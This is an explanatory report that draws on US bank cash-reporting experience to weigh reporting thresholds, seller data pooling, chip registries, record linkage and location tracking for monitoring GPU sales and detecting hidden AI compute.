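American banks have reported large cash transactions to the government since the 1970s. Their experience gives some idea of how many reports a similar rule for GPU orders would produce, what the reports would cost and whether investigators would use them.

### From a deposit to a report

A bank must file a currency transaction report when it knows it has received more than $10,000 in cash from or for the same person in one business day, even if no single deposit was that large. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 in cash in the morning, and an employee deposits another $5,000 for her at a different branch of the same bank in the afternoon. If the bank knows both deposits are for her, it must add them together and report the $11,000. It adds up withdrawals separately.

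GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) describes how banks report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000. Software often detects when a total passes that threshold. The bank then checks the identity of the person who brought the money, collects details of anyone they were acting for, and files the report electronically with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The form has 57 fields, including names, addresses, and identification and account numbers.

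A cash report doesn't imply wrongdoing. If the bank suspects a crime, it files a separate suspicious activity report explaining why, without telling the customer. The minimum amount for a suspicious activity report is usually $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected offence and whether the bank can identify a suspect, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

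A restaurant owner who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid a cash report commits the crime of structuring, even if she earned the money lawfully. Prosecutors have to prove that she meant to avoid the report. A bank that notices the pattern has to file a suspicious activity report. Bank staff told GAO that some customers split deposits because they dislike giving personal details, which may also count as structuring.

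Each bank adds up only its own transactions. If the owner takes $6,000 to each of two banks, neither has to file a cash report.

### Does the traders' form reach a computer shop?

GPU sellers in the US already have to report some large sales, but only when the customer pays in cash. Any American business that receives more than $10,000 in cash in one sale, or in several related ones, has to file Form 8300 within 15 days. A shop that takes $12,000 in notes for five graphics cards has to report the buyer's name, address and taxpayer number. It also has to describe the goods, with a serial number where there is one, so government records could link particular cards to a named buyer.

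Most bulk buyers would never appear in these reports, because bank transfers, credit cards and personal cheques don't count as cash. The engineering firm that buys 30 workstations pays its reseller's invoice by transfer. The $50 million that Alan Hao Hsu and his company received from China also came by wire.

The table shows how many reports of each kind FinCEN received in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The last column, based on Internal Revenue Service (IRS) figures, shows the share of investigations opened by the IRS's criminal division that year in which the main subject had such a report.

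| Report | Who files it | Number | IRS investigations with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | Banks, casinos, money transfer firms | 21.5 million | 66.8% |
| Suspicious activity report | Mostly the same firms | 4.8 million | 79.7% |
| Form 8300 | Other businesses | 420,400 | 11.5% |

### Do investigators use the reports?

Financial institutions filed about 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's website by the end of that period. Some agencies also copy the data into their own systems. In 2023, agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports through the two routes combined, according to GAO.

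The critics are almost certainly right that most reports go unread, but neither figure is the share of reports that anyone has ever read. The 5.4% leaves out the agencies' own systems, and the 3% covers only one year. Investigators can also read a summary without opening the report, or download thousands of reports and read none.

GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that banks' reports of large cash transactions were very useful but so numerous that analysing them was slow and expensive. The reporting threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972, when that sum was worth about $72,880 in 2023 money. GAO calculates that if the Treasury had adjusted the threshold for inflation, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%.

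FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs about $3.40 to file. Several banks and credit unions told GAO that a report costs them from $10 to $81, because managers and compliance staff check many reports by hand. At $3.40 each, the 21.5 million reports from 2025 cost about $73 million, and at $10 they cost $215 million. Privacy groups say the reports create a large government database of mostly lawful transactions.

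Investigators reply that they search the reports for a suspect's name instead of reading them one by one, so an unopened report may still be useful. An estimated 91% of agencies in GAO's survey considered cash reports important to their cases, and 76% thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. According to the IRS, in nearly half of the investigations its criminal division opened, the main subject had a cash report under $20,000. Such a report might not have helped the case, though, and the same person could have had larger ones. About 90% of agencies told GAO they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% thought this would have been about as efficient.

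The defenders' better argument, which many officials made to GAO, is that the rule pushes criminals who try to avoid the reports into behaviour that banks notice. Banks and other firms recorded suspected structuring, or splitting up transactions to avoid a report, more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023, although nobody knows how many cases they missed.

Cash reports rarely start an investigation. In 2025, 11.7% of the IRS division's new investigations began with a report filed with FinCEN. Cash reports started only 9.2% of these, or about 1% of all the division's new investigations (FinCEN). Suspicious activity reports started 89.3% of them, although there were less than a quarter as many suspicious activity reports as cash reports. A suspicious activity report was therefore roughly 40 times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation, if the reports came from a typical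 year.

For GPUs, this suggests that routine reports of large orders would mainly help officials check buyers they already suspected. Reports of orders that sellers found odd would probably produce more new leads, provided that sellers could recognise such orders.

The *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would raise the cash reporting threshold to $30,000 and have the Treasury adjust it for inflation every five years, according to *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), from Senator Kennedy's office. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the Treasury was working on higher thresholds that would account for how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS). The threshold was still $10,000 at the time.

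### What would a GPU rule count?

A bank has only one obvious thing to count, but a GPU seller could count cards, money or computing power. The choice makes a large difference, as four possible orders show. The prices are approximate.

| Order | Cards | Price | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 used V100s | 100 | $6,000 | 200,000 |
| 50 RTX 5080s | 50 | $50,000 | 180,000 |
| 50 RTX 5090s | 50 | $100,000 | 335,000 |
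| One server with eight H200s | 8 | $340,000 | 127,000 |

A threshold of 50 cards would miss the server. A threshold of $75,000 would miss the V100s and the RTX 5080s, and a shortage could raise an order's price above that threshold without adding any computing power. A threshold of 100,000 TPP, equal to about 15 RTX 5090s, would include all four orders.

TPP is therefore the best of these units, but it is harder for sellers to use. A shop would need an official list giving the TPP of each model, and a reseller whose invoice lists only "workstation" would have to look up the parts. A fixed TPP threshold would also go out of date as chips get faster, much as inflation has eroded the $10,000 limit. Reaching 100,000 TPP takes 50 V100s from 2017 but only two B300s. The rule would need regular review from the start, because the cash threshold has gone 50 years without a change.

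A rolling twelve-month window would suit GPUs better than a one-day window. With a one-day window, someone could buy 14 RTX 5090s every Monday and have 728 after a year without placing a reportable order. With a calendar-year window, a buyer could buy up to the limit in December and again in January.

When a bank reports a cash transaction, it names both the person at the counter and the person or company the money is for. A GPU report would similarly need to name both the dealer who placed the order and the end user. It should preferably also name the end user's parent company, because an organisation could otherwise hide the size of its purchases by ordering through several subsidiaries.

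Distributors' sales to dealers would also need different treatment, or the reports would fill up with deliveries to shops. The obvious solution is to exempt sales to dealers who report their own large orders, but the exemption has to be simple. Banks may exempt some business customers from cash reports, yet representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do, because proving that a customer qualifies costs more than filing the reports.

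### Could a structuring law work for GPUs?

A law could make it a crime to split GPU orders to avoid a report. Proving that purpose might be harder than with cash, since buyers often have lawful reasons to split an order. A university may buy cards from several departments' budgets, and during a shortage a company may have to buy five cards from each of six shops because none has 30 or each limits purchases.

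*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares structuring with attempts to hide AI hardware by spreading it over many small sites. Rahman argues that enforcers can detect structuring, so a regulator could likewise audit organisations it suspects of making undisclosed purchases. In one of his scenarios, training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B under a strict international limit would take about $441 million of hardware. He thinks private companies in market economies would find it hard to hide spending of that size.

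The argument is convincing for the buyer's total purchases but less so for individual orders. If a buyer kept every order below $50,000, spending $441 million would take more than 8,800 orders. Someone examining the buyer's accounts would notice that many, but a dealer who received three might not notice a pattern. A bank detects structuring because the same customer keeps using the same account, while a GPU buyer can use a dealer just once. Rahman's audits also require a suspect, so something else has to draw attention to the buyer first.

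### The exception for small orders

US chip rules briefly contained something close to a yearly reporting threshold. In January 2025, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips going to most of the world. An exception called Low Processing Performance exempted many small buyers, who could each receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s or 4,000 RTX 5090s.

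The exception capped the computing power each buyer could receive in a year, so an exporter could not have applied it reliably using only its own sales records. If a buyer had already received 20 million TPP from one exporter, a second could send only 6.9 million more, but the second exporter would not know this from its own invoices. It would have had to trust the buyer's word or get the total from someone who could see every shipment.

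BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2026, it formally removed the rule together with the exception, according to the National Law Review. The exception therefore offers a detailed design, but it provides no evidence of whether buyers would have reported their totals honestly or how many would have divided orders among subsidiaries.

The same November rule still adds up TPP, but its 12 million limit applies to remote use by restricted companies, not to one buyer's purchases. The new monthly reports come closer to tracking purchases, because they would let BIS keep the running total that exporters lacked, though only for US-owned buyers in five countries.

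The exception's limit of 26.9 million TPP was also far too high to serve as a reporting threshold for dispersed GPUs. It is 269 times the 100,000 TPP used above, so a company could equip hundreds of small offices before reaching it.

### How many alarms would be false?

A report is a false alarm if the buyer turns out to have an ordinary purpose. The number of false alarms is:

false alarms = orders × share above the threshold − orders of real concern above the threshold

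Nobody has measured these quantities for GPUs, so every input in this example is an assumption:

- Organisations in one large country place 1 million GPU orders a year.
- 2% of the orders exceed 100,000 TPP.
- 0.05% are of real concern, for example because the buyer plans to smuggle the cards or secretly assemble a large AI system.
- Buyers of concern know the threshold and keep 80% of their orders below it.

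Sellers then report 20,000 orders (1 million × 0.02). Only 100 of the 500 orders of concern (1 million × 0.0005) exceed the threshold, so the rule misses the other 400. The remaining 19,900 reports, or 99.5%, are false alarms.

Most reports would be false alarms, mainly because the orders of concern are rare. Even if sellers reported all 500 of them, there would be 19,900 false alarms, or almost 98% of all reports.

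A high false-alarm rate may still be acceptable if each check takes little time. If an official spends half an hour on each report, 20,000 reports take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people. Filing would also cost sellers a modest amount, about $1.6 million in total even at $81 a report, the highest figure banks gave GAO. The 400 missed orders are a more serious weakness than the false alarms.

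### What changes when sellers pool their data?

Pooling sellers' records makes it possible to add up each buyer's orders over 12 months and report every order by a buyer whose total exceeds the threshold. Suppose this links 300 of the 400 missed orders to their buyers, while the other 100 are still missed because the buyers used false names. The rule also covers lawful buyers, such as a design studio that buys two cards a month. Suppose they account for 30,000 more reported orders.

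The threshold could then be higher, because a yearly total is larger than a single order. At 1 million TPP a year, or about 150 RTX 5090s, the design studio would again fall below the threshold. The last column assumes that 5,000 lawful orders and 350 orders of concern remain.

| | Separate sellers, 100,000 TPP per order | Pooled, 100,000 TPP a year | Pooled, 1 million TPP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
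| Reported orders | 20,000 | 50,300 | 5,350 |
| Orders of concern found | 100 | 400 | 350 |
| Share of all 500 found | 20% | 80% | 70% |
| False alarms | 19,900 | 49,900 | 5,000 |
| False alarms per order of concern found | 199 | 125 | 14 |

Pooling with the same threshold finds four times as many orders of concern but produces two and a half times as many false alarms. With the higher threshold, it still finds 350 of the 500, and officials examine only about a quarter as many orders as they would without pooling. They would also receive all of a buyer's orders together, so checking one buyer might settle 20 reports.

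The result depends heavily on how common the orders of concern are. If there were only 50 a year and pooling found the same 70%, officials would get 35 useful reports and 5,000 false alarms, or about 143 false alarms for each useful report. The result also depends on buyers using recognisable names. A smuggler with ten shell companies could keep each below 1 million TPP, and the pooled data would help only if somebody could link the companies.

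US law lets registered financial institutions share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorist financing, but they do so on a small scale. More than 7,200 had registered by 2025, yet only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports that year, 1.4% of the total, mentioned such an exchange (FinCEN). Registration is voluntary, and GPU dealers would have an extra reason not to join a similar scheme because they guard their customer lists.

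FinCEN can also send suspects' names to financial institutions and ask them to search their accounts and transactions. In 2025, it sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive replies, about nine per name. An export authority could send names to large GPU sellers in the same way, but these searches would miss buyers whom nobody suspected.

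## Combining the records into a map of computing power

Sellers' pooled records could give a regulator a map of who holds how many GPUs of which kind and, ideally, where. Somebody would have to collect the records, work out which entries refer to the same buyer, and estimate how much was still missing. Several groups have proposed ways to build such a map, mostly for data-centre chips.

### Four ways to collect the records

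The most ambitious design is a chip registry, which *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) proposed for high-performance AI chips outside the United States. Anyone who exported such chips, re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country would send BIS the serial numbers, the models, the end user's name and the destination site. BIS staff would keep these records in one database and update it at each transfer.

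A seller who enters a false name in a registry runs little risk if nobody checks. Grunewald and Aird therefore wanted officials to pick chips from the registry at random and either visit them or have the owner post them in for inspection at short notice. If a share p of the registered chips is missing and officials check n chips, the chance of discovering at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

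Grunewald and Aird wrote that BIS would have to check 500 chips to be 90% confident that smugglers had not taken 10,000 from a stock of 1 million. By this formula, 500 checks give more than 99% confidence, and about 230 are enough for 90%. Inspecting data-centre chips would therefore take even less work than they thought.

Gaming cards would be harder to check. If a registry listed 150 million of them, 10,000 missing cards would be one in 15,000. Officials would need to check about 69,000 cards, many of them in private homes, to be 99% confident of finding at least one that was missing.

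Grunewald and Aird estimated that a registry with inspections would cost BIS $10 million to $12 million a year and require about one full-time employee at each exporting company. They expected exporters to have most of the data already, which is plausible for a large server maker but not for a small reseller that never scans serial numbers. They also assumed that companies, rather than individuals, owned nearly all controlled chips, but later in the month they published, new export rules added the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

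*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an international chip registry. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a ledger, and auditors would search it for diverted chips and the company responsible. Each chip would get a physical identifier during production, although how to add one cheaply is an open question. Sastry, Heim and colleagues present the registry as an option rather than a recommendation, and they disagree among themselves about which of the paper's ideas are desirable.

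Rahman argues that a registry would also make it harder to hide AI training by spreading it over many small sites, because dispersed training is less efficient and so needs more chips. But the registry would miss chips sold before it began, and a developer could combine these with newer ones. The audits of suspected buyers that Rahman proposes could help, because auditors could also look for spending on buildings and staff.

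With periodic returns, sellers report at fixed intervals instead of at each sale. BIS's monthly reports already work this way for some exports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would begin with a single large return covering the past few years. The treaty aims to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, and it would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Measured by TPP, 16 H100s are equivalent to about 38 RTX 5090s, which could fit in an office.

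Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, national authorities would collect past sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors, then compare them with what owners had declared. The drafters rate this as very useful for finding groups of at least 1,000 H100s, but only somewhat useful for groups of 100 or 16. These ratings are based on their judgement rather than a trial. Their timetable allows ten days to find the groups above 1,000 and two years for the smallest ones. Owners of a single H100 would never have to register it.

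Under tracing on request, the records stay with sellers until somebody finds a suspicious chip, which is how police trace guns. Investigators already do something similar by hand. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping Nvidia GPUs to China through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. The other case, the EarthMade indictment, involves more than $300 million of servers. In both cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had left.

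*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three papers on security hardware that could prove how somebody uses an AI chip, suggests auditing sellers of consumer cards instead of checking the chips. An authority would ask randomly chosen distributors for documents showing that a sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

The inspection formula also applies to a distributor's sales records. If 2% of the distributor's cards went to a hidden buyer, a sample of 150 cards has a 95% chance of including at least one of those cards. If auditors recognise only half of the false entries, they need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. But distributors sell mostly to shops and dealers, so the auditors would also have to check the shops' records, which don't name buyers who paid cash. An audit could therefore show that a dealer's business was plausible, but not that every card went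 to a gamer.

| Design | What the seller sends | Who keeps the records | What starts a check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Every transfer, with serial numbers, user and site | The authority | Each sale, or a random inspection | Older chips and unreported resales |
| Periodic returns | Buyers, models and quantities | Both | A date in the calendar | Changes after delivery |
| Tracing on request | The next buyer of one chip | The sellers | Somebody finds a chip | Collections that nobody has found |
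| Random audits | Documents for a sample of sales | The sellers | A random draw | Anonymous shop sales |

### Should consumer cards be exempt?

Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer cards, as long as they limit the cards' usefulness in large clusters and stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice if a government or a major company used gaming cards on a large scale. Major companies avoid these cards today for legal and practical reasons, even though the cards can offer better value than data-centre chips.

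Smaller groups could still buy some cards and use them to run or adapt an AI model. Aarne and Petrie consider this a limited danger as long as developers keep their most powerful models secure. Even if the danger proved greater, governments could hardly recall the cards already in people's homes, so restricting new ones would burden lawful buyers while a large supply of old ones remained available to everyone else.

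The case is most convincing on old cards. It is weaker in claiming that there are probably too few consumer GPUs for anyone to build a useful stockpile. The industry shipped 44.8 million graphics cards in 2025. One per cent of that is 448,000 cards, and if they were all RTX 5080s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 100,000 H100s. Gaming cards would be much less useful than this figure suggests, because they have less memory and slower connections to each other, but a shortage of cards would not be the obstacle. Some commercial buyers also seem less reluctant than major companies to use gaming cards, judging by the workshops that rebuild them for AI.

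Somebody would also have to notice the stockpiling, and an audit of distributors would help with that. Aarne and Petrie also mention a small tax on features such as fast networking, which would encourage manufacturers to sell gamers cards that work poorly in clusters. This approach doesn't require buyers' names.

### Which entries belong to the same buyer?

Record linkage means deciding which entries in different datasets refer to the same buyer or item. An analyst first puts names and addresses into a standard form, so that "Rd" and "Road" match. Software then scores pairs of entries by how much they have in common, and a person reviews the uncertain pairs. The entries below are invented examples from five sellers.

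| Seller | Buyer as entered | Address | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller A | Northgate Rendering LLC | 18 Mill Road, Suite 4 | 40 |
| Reseller B | North Gate Render | 18 Mill Rd | 35 |
| Online shop | Bluefin Studio | 18 Mill Road, Suite 9 | 30 |
| Reseller C | Mill Road Dental | 18 Mill Road, Suite 2 | 2 |
| Distributor | Reseller A | A warehouse | 40 |

North Gate Render is a spelling variant of Northgate Rendering. Bluefin Studio is a shell company with the same owner, while the dentist is a neighbour. The distributor's 40 cards are the same ones that Reseller A sold to Northgate, so adding both entries would count them twice. The five entries add up to 147 cards, but Northgate's owner has 105. Matching only identical names would give Northgate 40 cards, and matching by building would give 107.

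Double counting is the easiest of these problems to fix. The analyst can leave out sales to any dealer that files its own records, or remove repeated serial numbers if both companies scanned them. A matching tax number would show that the spelling variant refers to the same company. But the shell company has its own tax number, so the analyst would need to link it through a shared director, telephone number or bank account.

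How much should a shared address count? Suppose two sellers each have 10,000 customers, of whom 2,000 are the same. There are 100 million possible pairs, so the odds that a random pair is a true match are about 1 to 50,000. If true matches share a postcode 90% of the time and other pairs 0.1% of the time, a shared postcode makes a match 900 times as likely:

900 ÷ 50,000 = 0.018

That is still a chance of less than 2%. If the telephone numbers also agree, which happens for 70% of true matches and 0.01% of other pairs, the odds are multiplied by 7,000. They become 126 to 1, or a chance of about 99%.

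The second step assumes that the two clues are independent, but dozens of unrelated companies in a serviced office may share both a postcode and a receptionist's telephone number. The analyst would then be almost certain that two different companies were the same. This is a serious risk in a search for hidden computing power, because small startups and shell companies both use such offices.

Linked sales records would have to reveal smuggling networks like the one Grunewald and Aird imagined, in which an average of three shell companies buy from each distributor and each orders about 100 GPUs a year. A distributor would see about three unremarkable customers. If 20 distributors pooled their customer lists, an analyst would have about 60 shell companies to connect, which together buy about 6,000 GPUs a year. They estimated that a network of this kind could bring 1,500 GPUs into China in 2025,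 but their 95% range ran from 10 to 190,000, so the scenario is better evidence of the method of smuggling than of its scale.

### Estimating the buyers on neither list

Even perfect linkage finds only buyers who appear in some record. Statisticians can estimate how many are missing by comparing two lists, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The formula is:

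N = n1 × n2 / m

Here N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of buyers on both. Suppose resellers' files name 4,000 organisations with at least ten fast GPUs, repair files name 1,000, and 400 are on both. The resellers' files contain 40% of the organisations in the repair files, so they presumably contain about 40% of all such organisations:

4,000 × 1,000 / 400 = 10,000

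The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a buyer's chance of being on the other. This assumption fails for sales lists because an organisation that buys openly on account is also more likely to register its hardware and ask for repairs. Suppose there are really 10,000 organisations, half of them open and half secretive. The open ones have a 70% chance of being in the resellers' files and an 18% chance of being in the repair files, while the secretive ones have chances of 10% and 2%. The lists again contain 4,000 and 1,000 names, but now 640 names are on both. The formula gives an estimate of only 6,250 organisations, and most of those it misses are secretive.

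Two distributors' lists can overlap too little, because many customers stay with one distributor for its credit terms, and the estimate is then too high. Missed matches between the lists also raise the estimate. If software recognises only 320 of the 400 shared names in the first example, the estimate rises from 10,000 to 12,500. An analyst could combine three or more lists to measure some of these patterns, but buyers who avoid every list would still be missing.

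### Comparing customer lists without revealing them

Distributors guard their customer lists, so they would be more willing to take part if they could compare buyers without showing each other the names. One technique for this, private set intersection, finds the entries that two lists share.

Suppose distributors A and B use a public formula to turn each customer's tax number into a large number, x. Distributor A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, and B uses its own secret power, b. They exchange the results, and each then applies its own power to the other's list. A customer on both lists ends up with the same value on each, because:

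(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a

The calculation uses arithmetic that makes it impractical to work back to x. Both secret powers are necessary because, if the distributors exchanged tax numbers scrambled without them, B could scramble every tax number in the country the same way and look for matches.

If each distributor shuffles the other's list before returning it, they learn only how many customers they share, which is all the two-list estimate needs. Comparing two lists of a million customers each takes about 4 million calculations. At an assumed 10,000 a second, one processor core would finish in less than seven minutes.

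A regulator would usually want to know something else, such as which buyers exceeded 100 cards across all sellers. Secure multi-party computation can answer this by splitting each figure into random parts. Suppose A sold a company 60 cards and B sold it 50. Each distributor sends one part of its figure to each of three servers, run by different organisations:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
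|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor A's parts | 13 | 92 | −45 | 60 |
| Distributor B's parts | −20 | 31 | 39 | 50 |
| Sum | −7 | 123 | −6 | 110 |

No server can determine how many cards either distributor sold. With further steps, the servers can check whether the combined total exceeds 100 and reveal the company's identity only if it does.

In January 2008, Danish sugar-beet farmers used secure multi-party computation to trade the right to grow beet. About 1,200 farmers submitted bids that they wanted to hide from the sugar company Danisco, because the bids could reveal how profitable their farms were. Danisco, the growers' association and a research group each ran part of the system, which computed the market price in about half an hour, though building it took a research project. GPU sellers would be protecting a similar commercial secret, but they would need to repeat the calculation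 regularly for far more customers.

These techniques also depend on honest distributors and tidy data. A distributor could leave out a customer, or add every company in the business register to its list to discover which ones buy from its rival, so somebody would still have to audit the lists. Variant spellings and shell companies would also still be problems.

### How much of the market could the map cover?

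To estimate coverage, the share of units whose present holder is on record, multiply three figures for each sales channel and add the results:

coverage = sum of (share of units × share with a named buyer × share still with that buyer)

The table applies this to the GPUs sold in one country in one year, as they would stand three years later. Every input is an assumption. The shares in the fourth column come from assuming that consumers resell 15% of their cards each year and organisations about 7%.

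| Channel | Share of units | Buyer named | Still with that buyer | Coverage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop counters | 25% | 20% | 61% | 3.1 |
| Online shops and marketplaces | 35% | 95% | 61% | 20.3 |
| Ready-built gaming PCs | 20% | 50% | 61% | 6.1 |
| Resellers to organisations | 15% | 90% | 80% | 10.8 |
| Server makers | 5% | 95% | 80% | 3.8 |
| All channels | 100% | | | 44 |

The records would therefore name the right holder for about 44% of the GPUs. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

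| Assumption | Lower case | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers resell 25% or 5% of cards a year | 35% | 56% |
| Shops name none or 80% of buyers at the counter | 41% | 53% |
| Resellers name 60% or 100% of organisations | 40% | 45% |
| Sellers with 60% or 100% of sales take part | 26% | 44% |

Within these ranges, consumers' resale rate makes the largest difference, closely followed by whether sellers take part. A regulator can do more about sellers' participation than about consumers' resale. Better records at resellers would add little, because most resellers' records already include the buyer's name.

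Counting computing power instead of cards raises coverage only from 44% to 51%. This assumes that server GPUs average a TPP of 16,000, workstation cards 4,000 and gaming cards 3,000. On those figures, server makers' 5% of units account for about 21% of the computing power.

Both results are averages across all buyers. Somebody who wants to hide 500 cards would pay cash, use false names and buy second-hand, so coverage of such buyers would be far lower. The map would be better at showing where ordinary users have their GPUs than at finding the few people avoiding it.

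### How does per-chip tracking compare?

Unlike a sales record, per-chip tracking could recheck a chip's location every hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains the usual method. A chip sends signed replies to servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. The main danger is that somebody extracts the secret key that signs the replies and uses it to make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

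Uncertainty about signal delays also limits how precisely a GPU can be located. Light travels about 200 km in a millisecond through optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of uncertainty could let a smuggler move a GPU about 100 km undetected. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the GPU's package and installing a private mobile network at each approved site. In their simulations, ordinary replies varied by 2.6 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 260 km, and the system detected every attempt to relay signals from 300 km away.

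That would be accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell two offices in Penang apart. The simulations used a single device on an otherwise idle network, and nobody has built the hardware. The design is meant for data centres and company sites, not for gaming cards in homes.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware-based ways to oversee AI computing and found that those most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. One group, built-in meters that count a chip's calculations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach wide use, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Rahman adds that owners can't retrofit tracking to many existing chips. Sales records, by contrast, already exist and include chips from years ago. They also include servers that companies keep in their own buildings,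 which Ansari notes are missing from cloud providers' records.

In the coverage example, sales records alone covered 51% of the computing power. As a rough comparison, perfect tracking on every server GPU, and on no other card, would let the authority locate 21% of the computing power and 5% of the units. Adding this tracking to the sales records would raise coverage to about 56% of the computing power.

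That is a small gain, but it would come from the chips smugglers value most. A tracked GPU that a shell company moved to Shenzhen would fail its next check, even if the sales records still listed it in Bangkok. Tracking can't identify who controls the shell company, so an investigator would still need the sales records to find out who bought the GPU.

### Privacy, trade secrets and borders

A registry of every gaming card would give the government a list of hardware that people have at home. Sastry and colleagues ask how a corrupt or oppressive government might use a registry, and suggest limiting it to certain chips or to large quantities. Periodic reports on large buyers, backed by random audits, would stay within that limit.

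Scher and Thiergart point out that per-chip tracking might reveal only a chip's general location, which could make it less intrusive in that respect. But it would continue for as long as the owner used the chip. The 5G design would also stop a chip from working if it failed its checks, which would give the authority much more power over the owner than a sales record does.

Companies also have reason to object, because a central chip registry would reveal which of them were expanding and how fast. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of reports on AI training would attract commercial and foreign spies, and that staff moving between the regulator and rival companies could carry secrets. The registry would raise the same problem. Tracing and audits avoid most of it because the full records stay with the sellers, but the authority then has no map to search.

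Borders limit all four designs, because an authority can usually compel only the sellers in its jurisdiction to share records. Grunewald and Aird's registry would rely on US export law, so it wouldn't include chips that Americans bought and kept in the country. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, each country would collect its own records, and foreign inspectors would check samples.

Aarne and Petrie warn that a government may be able to make its companies falsify the records they show inspectors. A second country's records offer a partial check. If a factory in Taiwan ships 5,000 GPUs to a distributor in another country, both companies should have a record of the shipment. To hide those GPUs, the distributor's government would have to change the Taiwanese company's records as well as the distributor's. It could more easily falsify records of later sales within its own borders, because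 no foreign company would have a copy.
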